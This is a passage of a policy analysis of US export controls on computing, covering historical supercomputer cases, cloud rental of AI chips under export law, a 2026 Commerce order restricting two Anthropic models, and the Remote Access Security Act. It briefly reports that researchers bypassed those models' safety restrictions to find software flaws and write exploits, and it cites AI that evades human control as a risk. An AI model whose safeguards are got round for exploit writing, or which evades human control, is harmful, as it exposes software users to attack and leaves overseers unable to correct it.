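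IBM pleaded guilty in July 1998 and agreed to pay $8.67 million, the maximum penalty. Early reports had described a single IBM system at Arzamas-16, but the American government now counted 16 computers. In September 1999, more than two and a half years after Mikhailov's announcement, the American government said Russia had moved them to a civilian "open computing center", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*. Russia maintained that American negotiators had promised it supercomputers in return for signing the nuclear test ban treaty, but Clinton's officials denied this.

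### Rising thresholds and linked computers

Controls on supercomputers worked reasonably well until the mid-to-late 1980s. Johnston attributes this to the machines being large, few and dependent on long-term support from their makers, so a secret buyer would have struggled to acquire and run one. As ordinary computers became faster, the government kept raising the computing speed at which its restrictions applied.

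| Date | American rule |
| --- | --- |
| June 1991 | Safeguards on exports from 195 MTOPS |
| September 1993 | Definition of a supercomputer raised to 2,000 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | Limit lowered to 1,500 MTOPS |
| October 1995 | For Russia and China, a licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military users and 7,000 for civilian ones |
| November 1997 | Sellers must notify the government of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to these and other countries |
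| July 1999 | Planned limits for Russia of 6,500 MTOPS for military users and 12,300 for civilian ones |

The 1995 rule came closest to the popular version of the precedent, because it set a higher limit for a Russian weather service than for a Russian weapons laboratory. But under the limits planned in 1999, a civilian buyer in Russia could have bought a computer faster than the IBM system at Arzamas-16, reportedly capable of 10,000 MTOPS. The main barrier to a weapons laboratory getting such a computer would then have been the seller's knowledge of its customer.

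HPC Select News' *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers* (1993) records the industry's praise for the first big increase, and the technical case for it was strong. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, told senators in June 1997 that shops were selling personal computers faster than 195 MTOPS for less than $2,000, and that the average single processor reached 655 MTOPS (U.S. Senate, *Proliferation and U.S. Export Controls*, 1997). On paper, three of these processors together came close to the 2,000 MTOPS limit, and eleven exceeded 7,000 MTOPS.

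Adding up the machines' ratings overstates what such a group can do, but buyers could also upgrade a machine past a threshold after delivery. Johnston cites reports from 1997 that China had bought hundreds of American machines rated at about 1,900 MTOPS and added circuit boards that raised them above the 2,000 MTOPS limit.

Goodman and colleagues had described the problem at a meeting of American and Russian scientists in 1992. One of the scientists, Ivan Sofronov, was head of computational mathematics at Arzamas-16. Goodman's group noted that tens or hundreds of microprocessors would fit in a suitcase, and that IBM was advertising a cluster of its RS/6000 workstations that had replaced a Cray X-MP at Lawrence Livermore, an American weapons laboratory. The group recommended much lighter controls on any model that had sold 100,000 units. Arzamas-16 later obtained computers from IBM's RS/6000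 line.

They still saw some hope for control, because software that made thousands of processors work together efficiently was scarce and the hardware was of little use without it. They also thought the safest way to give Russians access was to let them use government-run computers in the United States or another NATO country, in person or remotely, because the host could then rule out diversion in a conflict. But they acknowledged that it had long been difficult to tell one application from another when access was remote.

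International support for the controls had also weakened. CoCom ended in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gave members no veto over each other's sales. An American company that was refused a licence could therefore lose the order to a foreign competitor, although in 1997 only the United States and Japan made complete supercomputers.

After the Russian and Chinese cases, Congress tightened export controls. A law that Clinton signed on 18 November 1997 required exporters to give notice before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries including China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia, according to the Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers*. If any of five agencies objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997) adds that the government had to verify how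 buyers used many of the machines. The law corrected the main fault of the 1995 rule, which had left the decision to the seller. But draft regulations in January 1998 would have let buyers report on their own use, and Milhollin accused the Commerce Department of treating supercomputers "like blenders and fishing rods".

### How much weapons designers needed supercomputers

Reinsch told the Senate that building a nuclear weapon "does not require sophisticated computers". Studies for the government before the 1995 changes had found that the computing power needed to develop nuclear weapons was already widely available abroad. Reinsch was defending a policy that favoured exports, but the CIA's assessment of the Galaxy-II supports his claim. The CIA judged the machine adequate for modelling nuclear weapons, although it was only about as fast as a Western workstation costing less than $100,000.

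The other side worried more about countries improving their nuclear weapons than about countries building their first. Senator John Glenn warned in 1989 that a country could acquire a nuclear arsenal without exploding or even assembling a bomb. In October 1997 the House National Security Committee concluded that computers well below 7,000 MTOPS mattered for American security. Diamond explains that weapons scientists compare a simulated explosion with data from real tests to judge whether an ageing warhead still works, and that simulation is critical for assessing new designs without testing.

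These views are compatible. A state can build a basic bomb without a supercomputer, but a state that already has test data can use a faster machine to maintain and refine its weapons, especially once it has stopped testing. The refusal to supply Russia's laboratories is therefore easier to justify than the delay in Bangalore. Russia had decades of test results and had just signed the test ban, whereas India had carried out one nuclear explosion, in 1974. India's missile work was a separate and more immediate concern.

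### The popular version of the precedent

The claim that Washington let the Soviet Union forecast the weather but not simulate nuclear weapons combines cases from different countries and decades.

| Buyer | Purpose | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet weather service | Forecasting | Refused, 1977 |
| Indian weather service | Monsoon forecasting | Smaller model approved, 1987 |
| Soviet reactor researchers | Nuclear safety | Approved, 1990 |
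| Indian Institute of Science | Research | No decision; India withdrew, 1992 |
| Chinese weather service | Forecasting | Approved, 1993 |
| Russian weather service | Forecasting | Contract signed, probably by 1996; terms unclear |
| Russian weapons laboratories | Weapons reliability and declared civilian uses | Refused, 1996 |

The one major Soviet attempt to buy an American weather supercomputer failed. This is the best-documented Soviet case, and it contradicts the claim that weather services could get supercomputers. Alexandrov did run climate models on an American Cray, but as a supervised visitor, and the United States later barred him from its supercomputers.

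American officials consistently tried to keep powerful computers out of Soviet weapons work, but they approved computers for Soviet nuclear physics in the early 1970s and for reactor safety in 1990. Their decisions depended on whether they thought the machine was fast enough to be dangerous, how well they could monitor it, and how much they feared the buyer at the time.

The origin of the Soviet version of the claim is unclear. It may have come from the later weather sales and a memory of Soviet scientists using American machines. India's XMP-14 is a more accurate example for anyone who cites the claim as a model for AI chips or cloud computing. India got a smaller machine than it wanted, for a single user with a predictable workload, and American security was on site for several years.

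## What export law now says about renting computing power

Renting out a chip is generally not an export under American law, because the chip stays where it is. The November 2026 rule restricts large rentals from foreign data centres to Chinese companies, but a data centre in Texas can generally still rent those companies the same chips without a licence.

### What counts as an export

The EAR apply to several kinds of event. Sending an item out of the United States is an export, and sending it from one foreign country to another is a re-export. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country, even if the item never moves. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. "Technology" here means information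 needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as a blueprint, and not the product itself.

A customer in Shanghai who rents a server in Texas sends it programs and data and receives results. The server does not leave Texas, and the customer gets no plans for building one, so the provider has exported nothing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out in *Cloud Computing* (2013) that the regulations did not directly discuss cloud computing. Companies relied instead on letters in which BIS had answered specific questions.

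### The advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

On 13 January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told an unnamed company that selling computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau reasoned that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The answer would change if the provider sent the customer controlled software, or gave instructions or technical help that were not publicly available.

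The opinion left a gap over who exports the results of a customer's work. BIS reasoned that the customer benefits most when the results leave the country, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But the rules define an exporter as a person in the United States. If a customer in Shanghai downloads controlled data from a server in Texas, neither the customer nor the provider is normally the exporter.

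The same letter weakened an existing safeguard. At the time, companies could export certain computers without an individual licence, under an exception called APP, as long as nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not access them in person or over a network. BIS confirmed that this condition still applied when a cloud provider received such a computer. But it waived the condition where a customer's work might run on any of many machines and the provider could not tell which, so a provider could avoid the restriction by pooling its computers. This reasoning suits customers who store files or run occasional jobs, but it fits AI training poorly because a customer training a large model usually reserves particular servers for weeks or months.

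In its 2011 opinion, BIS concluded that a provider does not need deemed-export licences for foreign employees who maintain its systems and might see customers' controlled data, because the provider is not the exporter of that data. The provider may still need a licence to give those employees other controlled technology. *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, from the compliance website Learn Export Compliance, describes this as the second of three opinions that together let providers serve customers abroad without a licence.

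The third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), extended the reasoning from computers to software. A foreign customer who uses a program on an American server sends data and gets processed data back, but never downloads the program. BIS therefore found no export of software, even when the program contained restricted encryption and the user was a foreign government. It warned, however, that there might be an export of technology. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* calls this a "literalist" view, because someone using a program remotely gets the same benefit as someone who has installed it.

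These letters gave the industry less protection than it assumed. The 2009 opinion covered only the facts the company had described, including customers who ran "pre-determined programs" and a provider that could not see what they were running. BIS warned that different facts might bring different obligations. Renting a thousand of the fastest AI chips to one customer for a year is very different from the service the company described.

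### The same rental in Malaysia and in Texas

Suppose a software company headquartered in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 H100s for a year to train a commercial language model. At 15,824 TPP each, the chips total 15.8 million TPP, above the November rule's limit of 12 million.

The first offer comes from a Malaysian-owned data centre in Johor, which would have to buy the chips. Until November, an American distributor could ship them to such a buyer without a licence, so BIS could not use licence conditions to control their use. Tan noted in May that BIS could restrict foreign data centres through licence conditions but had not historically done so. The H200 rule of January 2026 was a partial exception, but it did not apply to Malaysia. Now that shipments to Malaysia need a licence, BIS can set conditions on which customers the operator serves.

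Because the rental exceeds the limit, it creates a second licence requirement if the distributor knows about it. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the distributor cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking. BIS will consider such applications case by case. If the exporter reports the sale, an American-owned data centre in Johor would avoid the first licence requirement but not the second.

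An operator whose chips are already in Johor can still need a licence to accept a new customer. When an operator starts providing a large service to a Chinese company, BIS treats this as an in-country transfer because the chips' end use has changed. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator had no part in the original export. The rule also removes a common exemption for foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so a Malaysian company can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign-made server.

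Renting 700 H100s would avoid the rule, because their combined TPP of 11.1 million is below the limit. The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which share work and data over a network as a unified whole. A customer could therefore rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected companies, though the rule might apply if it joined the sites together to train one model.

The 758 H100s that fit under the limit could supply in about five months the 2.8 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model. But at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would need more than ten years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations. The rule is therefore much better at keeping Chinese companies from training the largest models at a single foreign site than at stopping them from training useful ones.

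Now suppose an American company in Texas makes the same offer. It buys the chips within the United States, so it needs no export licence, and Tan points out that the same applies to a foreign company's American subsidiary. The November rule does not apply to the rental. Although BIS refers to data centres "wherever located", its licence requirement depends on an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer, and an in-country transfer can happen only in a foreign country. The advisory opinions treat the rental as a service. After training, the customer can download its model to Shanghai, because no entry on the Commerce Control List now covers model weights as such.

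BIS has closed off much of the computing power that Chinese companies could rent in data centres outside the United States, but they can still rent it inside the country. Tan warned that restricting only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States, though fear of American surveillance may limit the shift. The rule still makes little sense if its purpose is to deny Chinese companies computing power, because it restricts Malaysian data centre operators more than American ones.

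The rule does not entirely overturn the old advisory opinions, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. That seems right, because BIS has made the expected customer a reason to control the chip but has not declared that access to a computer is an export. Its claim that some earlier rentals were already unlawful is harder to reconcile with the opinions, though not impossible, since they never covered every use of an exported chip.

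### Weapons, sanctions and controlled technology

The company in Texas must still obey some rules that apply even without an export. The 2009 opinion also warned that a US person needs a licence for any service they know will directly help to make missiles in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. A US person can be a company or an individual, so the restriction also covers an American engineer working for the data centre in Johor.

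BIS applied such limits to AI in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025), issued on 13 May 2025. It described the statement as an update to its earlier opinions. The statement concerns AI models trained for companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. If somebody knows that such a model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, three activities may need a licence:

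- **Supplying chips.** An exporter sends advanced chips to any party, including a foreign cloud provider, that will use them for the training.
- **Changing their use.** A provider that already has the chips starts using them for the training, which counts as an in-country transfer.
- **Helping with the work.** A US person provides support, or performs any contract or service, that may assist the training.

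Only the third can apply to the rental in Texas, and whether it does depends on what the provider knows. The provider needs no licence if the Shanghai company wants to build a shopping assistant, but it needs one if it learns that the company is training a model to sort intercepted messages for Chinese military intelligence.

The statement is somewhat unclear about how much a provider has to know. Its introduction requires knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, but its descriptions of the individual activities mention only training for a company from one of the listed countries. The National Law Review reads it narrowly, as a control on training for weapons or military intelligence. That is the better reading, because the introduction governs all three activities, and a ban on all training for Chinese companies would have made most of the November rule unnecessary. The statement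 covers only training, whereas the November rule also covers running models.

The statement was guidance, so it added nothing to the regulations. But the law firm WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) explains that guidance of this kind gives exporters "knowledge", which can trigger a licence requirement. A company that has read BIS's warning signs will find it harder to claim later that it suspected nothing. BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if the companies had broken no rule. That threat may matter more than a fine to a Malaysian provider that needs new chips every few years.

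Treasury sanctions can forbid a service even if no item crosses a border. American sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, according to the Harvard Law Review. The United States has no comparable embargo on China, so an American provider mainly has to check whether a Chinese customer or its owners are on a sanctions list.

The last restriction concerns what a provider gives its customer besides computing time. If engineers in Texas share controlled design files or restricted technical advice with the customer in Shanghai, they export technology. If they share the same files with a Chinese employee of the customer who is visiting Texas, that is a deemed export. Ordinary login instructions and public manuals do not count.

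### Attempts to regulate cloud providers directly

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and their foreign resellers, be required to verify the identity of foreign customers and the people who own them. Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department based the proposal on the president's emergency economic powers, so it did not have to show that a rental was an export.

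Such a rule would have covered the data centre in Texas, and its main effect would have been to identify the Shanghai company. But the department would have needed a further decision to restrict accounts in a particular country or for a particular customer. The Biden administration left office without making the rule final. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the executive order on which the rule's section on AI training was based. In May 2026 Tan still described customer checks as something new legislation would require.

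The diffusion framework of January 2025 would have given the government more power over data centres abroad. BIS would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, so it could have attached conditions on access almost anywhere. The largest American cloud companies could have obtained a general authorisation, but only if they kept at least half of their AI computing capacity in the United States and no more than 7% in any one country outside a group of close allies. The framework would also have controlled the weights of very large closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which would have given the government some control over what left data centres in the United States.

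The Trump administration never enforced the framework, but companies spent 18 months unsure which parts still applied, until the November rule repealed it. The chip controls that predated the framework stayed in effect, as the National Law Review pointed out at the time. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS still claims worldwide jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with American technology, and it needs that jurisdiction to regulate data centres in third countries.

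The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS normally writes its own regulations. The rule already applies, but BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the limit or the definition of linked data centres.

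The table shows how the main restrictions in force in December 2026 apply to the two rentals.

| Restriction | Malaysian-owned site in Johor | American-owned site in Texas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence to deliver the chips | Required since 19 November | Not required |
| Licence conditions on later use | BIS can set them | No export licence to carry them |
| Licence to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Required, with 90 days' grace for existing services | Not required |
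| Ban on knowingly helping weapons or military-intelligence work without a licence | Covers American staff and suppliers, and transfers of the chips | Covers the provider and its staff |
| Treasury sanctions | Cover American participants and some foreign ones | Cover the provider |
| Duty to identify every foreign customer | None in general, but the operator must check for Chinese ownership | None in general |

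### The letter to Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took a much broader view of its powers over remote use, in a case about AI models instead of chips. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 12 June, according to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The letter required a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut off both models for all customers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that evening.

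The letter came after another American company warned officials that researchers had bypassed the models' safety restrictions and could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Accounts of what happened next conflict. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks reportedly said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic said that nobody had shown it a case in which the method produced a harmful result.

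Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is the EAR's restriction on items that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

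Neither legal basis fits the order well. The models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, as Mayer Brown accepts, but a rule about military intelligence in a few countries is a weak basis for restricting a Canadian law office or a French student. The statute on emerging technologies is a better basis if a model counts as "technology" in the legal sense, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter named no such item.

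Even if the models were controlled technology, BIS had to show that using one over a network was an export. The letter covered "sending or taking" a model out of the United States and "release" of it to foreigners. IAPS finds it unclear whether this included use through a website or API, because the user never receives the model's weights. Mayer Brown thinks the letter did treat such use as a release. Anthropic acted on that assumption, but its response is weak evidence of what the law means, because a company facing criminal penalties has good reason to comply with the broadest reading.

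The Harvard Law Review sets out several arguments against the broad reading. A user who sends a question gets an answer but doesn't see the model's weights, design or source code. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The EAR also exclude object code (the form of a program that machines run) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

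The department's best reply is that access could transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. But the comparison with object code weakens this reply, since the EAR do not treat the possibility of reverse engineering as a release. Rozenshtein, who called the government's legal authority plausible, has suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. This is more convincing for an answer that explains how to build a missile part than for a translated email. It would justify controlling particular answers, but the letter covered two entire models.

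The restriction lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. The parties settled the matter through private letters, and the department published no standard for when it would act again.

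On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. The court might have decided whether access is an export, but the order's withdrawal a week later left it with much less reason to do so.

Congress also got few answers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). In August, Senator Schiff's office asked the administration in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) to explain its policy within 30 days, and called for a law to govern such decisions. Mayer Brown interprets the Remote Access Security Act, which was then before the Senate, as a sign that lawmakers think BIS currently lacks power over remote access.

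Even if the department was right about AI models, its theory would not clearly cover rented chips. The deemed export rule applies to technology and source code, while a chip is a physical product, and a customer who runs a program on an H100 in Texas does not learn how to make one. When BIS wanted to restrict rentals five months later, it tied its new licence requirement to the delivery and use of chips abroad instead of relying on the theory behind the Anthropic letter.

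## The Remote Access Security Act and the case for and against it

The Remote Access Security Act (RASA) would add remote access to the activities that the government can control under the Export Control Reform Act, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The government would then no longer need to argue that remote access is an export, and BIS could regulate the rental of computing power in Texas as well as in Malaysia. RASA is stuck in the Senate, but the annual defence bill, whose text appeared on 8 December 2026, contains a provision with much the same purpose.

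### From the 2024 bill to the defence bill

The House passed an earlier version in 2024 as part of a package of China legislation, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to Tan. Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the current House bill, H.R. 2683, in April 2025. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51–0. On 12 January 2026 the House passed it under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds majority. The vote was 369 to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, a legislative tracking page.

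Two Republican and two Democratic senators, led by Dave McCormick, had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. Both bills went to the Senate Banking Committee, and neither has become law.

Supporters then looked to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets American defence policy. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so lawmakers often attach measures that might fail alone. In June 2026 the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) published a coalition letter asking Congress to include RASA. A month later, an article posted by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), listed three other bills that the Senate planned to attach:

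- The AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips they ship abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment.

On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills. RASA was not among them, but the AI Overwatch Act revived the issue of remote access. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by then the act included language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres.

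The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. Congress, 2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it would make the Commerce Department require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), who reported his reading in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, expected the House to vote as early as the same week. Neither they nor Faisal reports how the provision defines remote access, and that definition could matter as much as the licence requirement.

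### How the House and Senate texts differ

Such definitions can differ widely, as the two versions of RASA show. The table compares the House's *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress) with the Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| Question | House bill | Senate bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which items? | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
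| Which services? | Any network connection, including the internet or a cloud service | Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) only |
| Which users? | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Where is the user? | Anywhere except where the item is | Outside the United States, and not where the item is |
| What knowledge? | Access must be purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | No test in the definition |
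| What must the commerce secretary find? | Use of the item "could pose a serious risk" | Use of the item "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| When does the power end? | No end date | Ten years after enactment |

The House text covers far more of the economy. American export jurisdiction includes ordinary goods and software that are not on the Commerce Control List and that companies can sell to most of the world without a licence. A Canadian accountant who uses an American program over the internet would meet most of the House definition, but would be covered only if the secretary first found a serious risk.

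The Senate text's targets include any company located or headquartered in one of the four countries, or in Hong Kong or Macau, and any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A Chinese firm therefore could not avoid the restrictions by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. The targets also include an American carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai, because that company is located in China.

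Some House members may have thought they were voting on the narrower definition. In the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by "foreign persons of concern" from the four countries. That phrase is in the Senate text, but the bill before the House applied to any foreign person.

The House definition is narrower on knowledge because it requires access to be at least "negligent", which excludes access that nobody could reasonably have prevented. The House text also specifies that this wording does not make a criminal conviction easier. It is unclear whose negligence counts, since the wording describes access "by a foreign person" but the provider is usually the one who could have checked. The Senate definition has no minimum, which leaves BIS to decide how to treat a provider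 that a customer deceived.

The difference between "could pose" and "has demonstrated" may be the most important in practice. Under the House text, BIS could act on a forecast. The Senate text seems to require evidence of a danger that has already appeared. Its examples are training a model that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build, automates cyberattacks or evades human control, using tools for offensive hacking, and surveillance that undermines human rights. If BIS had to wait until a particular customer had trained such a model, it would be too late, because the customer would already have the weights. BIS could argue that similar use of the same type of chip elsewhere has demonstrated the risk, a reading the text allows but does not require.

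Both definitions exclude people who use the machine on site. The Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with hard drives full of training data would have had "remote access" if they connected from a hotel, but not if they worked inside the data centre.

### A managed platform and a rack of bare machines

Suppose a company in Shanghai wants to train a language model that takes 2.8 million chip-hours, the amount DeepSeek reported for its V3 model. It finds an American provider with 1,000 H100s available, on which the training will take nearly four months.

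The provider can offer the chips under two kinds of contract. The first is for IaaS, which the Senate bill covers. The company gets 1,000 bare machines, installs an operating system and its own training software, and restarts the job when a machine fails. The second is for platform as a service (PaaS), which the bill doesn't cover. The company uploads its data and training code to a managed platform, and the provider's software chooses the machines, divides the work among them, replaces any that fail and returns the finished weights.

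The chips, the computation and the finished model are the same under both contracts. If BIS restricted only the first contract, the provider could keep the customer by selling the second, and the customer might prefer it because the provider would do more of the work.

IAPS recommends adding PaaS to the Senate definition, along with any managed service that lets a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. It would keep the limit to items on the Commerce Control List. The revised definition would cover the Shanghai company's second contract without giving BIS power over every email program.

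The word "operate" would still cause arguments. A company that uploads its own model to a managed service and runs it there is operating a model, while one that sends questions to the provider's chatbot is probably just using software as a service (SaaS). But many providers also let customers adjust the provider's model with their own data and then question the adjusted version. BIS would need to say whether that counts as operating a model.

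The House text avoids the problem by covering every kind of service, but it also gives BIS clear authority over access to American AI models. That authority was in doubt when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026. The text could also cover remote use of chip-design software. IAPS does not consider this a reason to exclude SaaS. It suggests Congress could use the bill to specify what BIS may and may not do about AI models, so that the government relies less on powers written for other purposes. That would be better than more private letters to single companies, but the House text grants the power without setting those limits.

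### A power for BIS, and perhaps a duty

Both versions of RASA would let BIS require licences for remote access and penalise providers that ignored the requirement, but only after the commerce secretary found a serious risk and BIS wrote a rule. Until then, the Shanghai company could go on renting in Texas, because neither version itself contains a licence requirement, a performance threshold or a list of forbidden customers. Both require the Commerce Department to keep Congress informed of planned rules, and the House version adds that BIS does not need Congress's approval.

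Supporters have described the bill as doing more than it does. FDD Action summarised it as a measure to restrict companies tied to China and require American providers to check their customers, but the bill's texts contain no such requirement. Gabe Amo, who led the Democratic side in the House debate, said the bill "demands that the administration act", although it only allows the administration to do so.

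The defence bill would be different if McGuire's reading is right, because Commerce would have to issue a requirement. That duty might still change little if it were loosely worded, because BIS could satisfy it with a requirement that applied only to very large rentals and then approve most applications. The AI Overwatch Act also deals with rentals, but at an earlier stage. According to a summary on Capitol Releases, it would require the Commerce Department to certify to Congress that exports of advanced chips would not facilitate remote access by unauthorised parties.

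BIS's November rule already restricts large rentals by foreign data centres to Chinese companies, so RASA would add less now than it would have when the House passed it in January. It would still give BIS power over data centres in the United States and a firmer legal basis for rules on foreign ones.

### Arguments for controlling rentals

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, told the House that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either." Training a model on rented chips produces the same weights as training it on purchased ones, so a ban on sales alone leaves a large gap.

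But renting chips gives a customer less control than owning them. A provider can end a rental in minutes, and the customer can't take the chips apart, smuggle them to somebody else or put them in a weapon. Tan notes that autonomous weapons and some battlefield systems need chips on hand. The case for treating rental like sale is therefore good for training and intelligence analysis, where only the result matters, and weaker for military equipment. Huizenga's rule also implies that Chinese companies should have the same chance to rent the H200 as to buy it, and since January BIS has considered applications to sell it to China case by case.

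A second argument is that rentals probably add between a third and a little over half to the capacity that Chinese companies have at home, a large addition for a country that cannot make enough advanced chips. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

Sceptics reply that each renter is small. Tan gives the example of INF Tech, whose 2,300 Blackwell chips are enough to adjust a leading model but, in Tan's view, "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That underestimates the chips. If they are B200s, they equal about 5,300 H100s and could supply the computing time used to train DeepSeek V3 in about three weeks. A model that needs 10²⁶ operations would take them about 18 months at 40% of their theoretical speed. The 15,000 B200s that Tencent arranged to rent through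 a Japanese provider could train the same model in about 85 days. The largest models today may need far more computation, but a single rental can clearly be big enough to train a serious model.

The effect of a control would depend on how the renters responded. Some would use Chinese chips, buy smuggled ones or train smaller models. Others would wait, since the computing needed for a given result has been falling fast. A ban on renting 700,000 H100-equivalents would therefore reduce Chinese AI work by less than the amount done on those chips, though the shortage of chips in China would limit how much of that work could continue.

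Supporters also expect rental controls to protect American AI companies, which have spent billions of dollars developing their models. If Chinese competitors can use American chips to match those models sooner and more cheaply, they may take customers around the world. Nvidia argues that wide access to American computing keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology. Both can be true, because a Chinese developer that writes its software for Nvidia chips can depend on Nvidia while its model takes customers from American AI companies.

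The last argument in favour is that the power to restrict rentals would be useful in negotiations with China, and might win concessions even if it were never used. Tan points out that the Trump administration kept access to Chinese rare earths partly by suspending new export controls. Its other source of leverage, permission to buy American chips, is losing value because Beijing is pushing companies towards Chinese ones and has shown little enthusiasm for the H200. If Chinese companies could not rent better chips abroad, an offer to sell them chips slightly better than China's own would be worth more.

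This argument conflicts with the argument from national security. If renting advanced chips to China is dangerous, the United States should not trade the restriction away for magnets. Treating the restriction mainly as something to trade could also leave Chinese companies with their rentals, in which case the bill would not reduce their capacity. Under a duty like the one in the defence bill, the administration could still offer licences in a bargain, but it could no longer offer to leave rentals unregulated.

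### Arguments against

The first objection also concerns bargaining. Tan describes the case for restraint, which is that Washington can use cloud controls as leverage only once. A sudden cut-off would do the most harm if Chinese companies depended heavily on foreign data centres at the time. An early cut-off would gain Washington little and would encourage the companies to end that dependence.

"Only once" is an exaggeration, because BIS can tighten a licence rule in steps, as it has with chips since 2022, and it has already begun with the November rule. The argument also leaves out that if Washington waits until 2028 to cut off a customer, the customer keeps every model it trained before then. The power to cut off access is more useful against running models than against training them, because a company that serves users needs chips every day.

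#### Retaliation

China has previously responded to a US export control with a much more damaging one of its own. In 2025, the United States extended its controls to companies majority-owned by restricted Chinese firms. China's Ministry of Commerce responded by imposing sweeping limits on rare earth exports, and both governments backed down under a one-year truce. According to Tan, China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing, on which American weapons makers depend.

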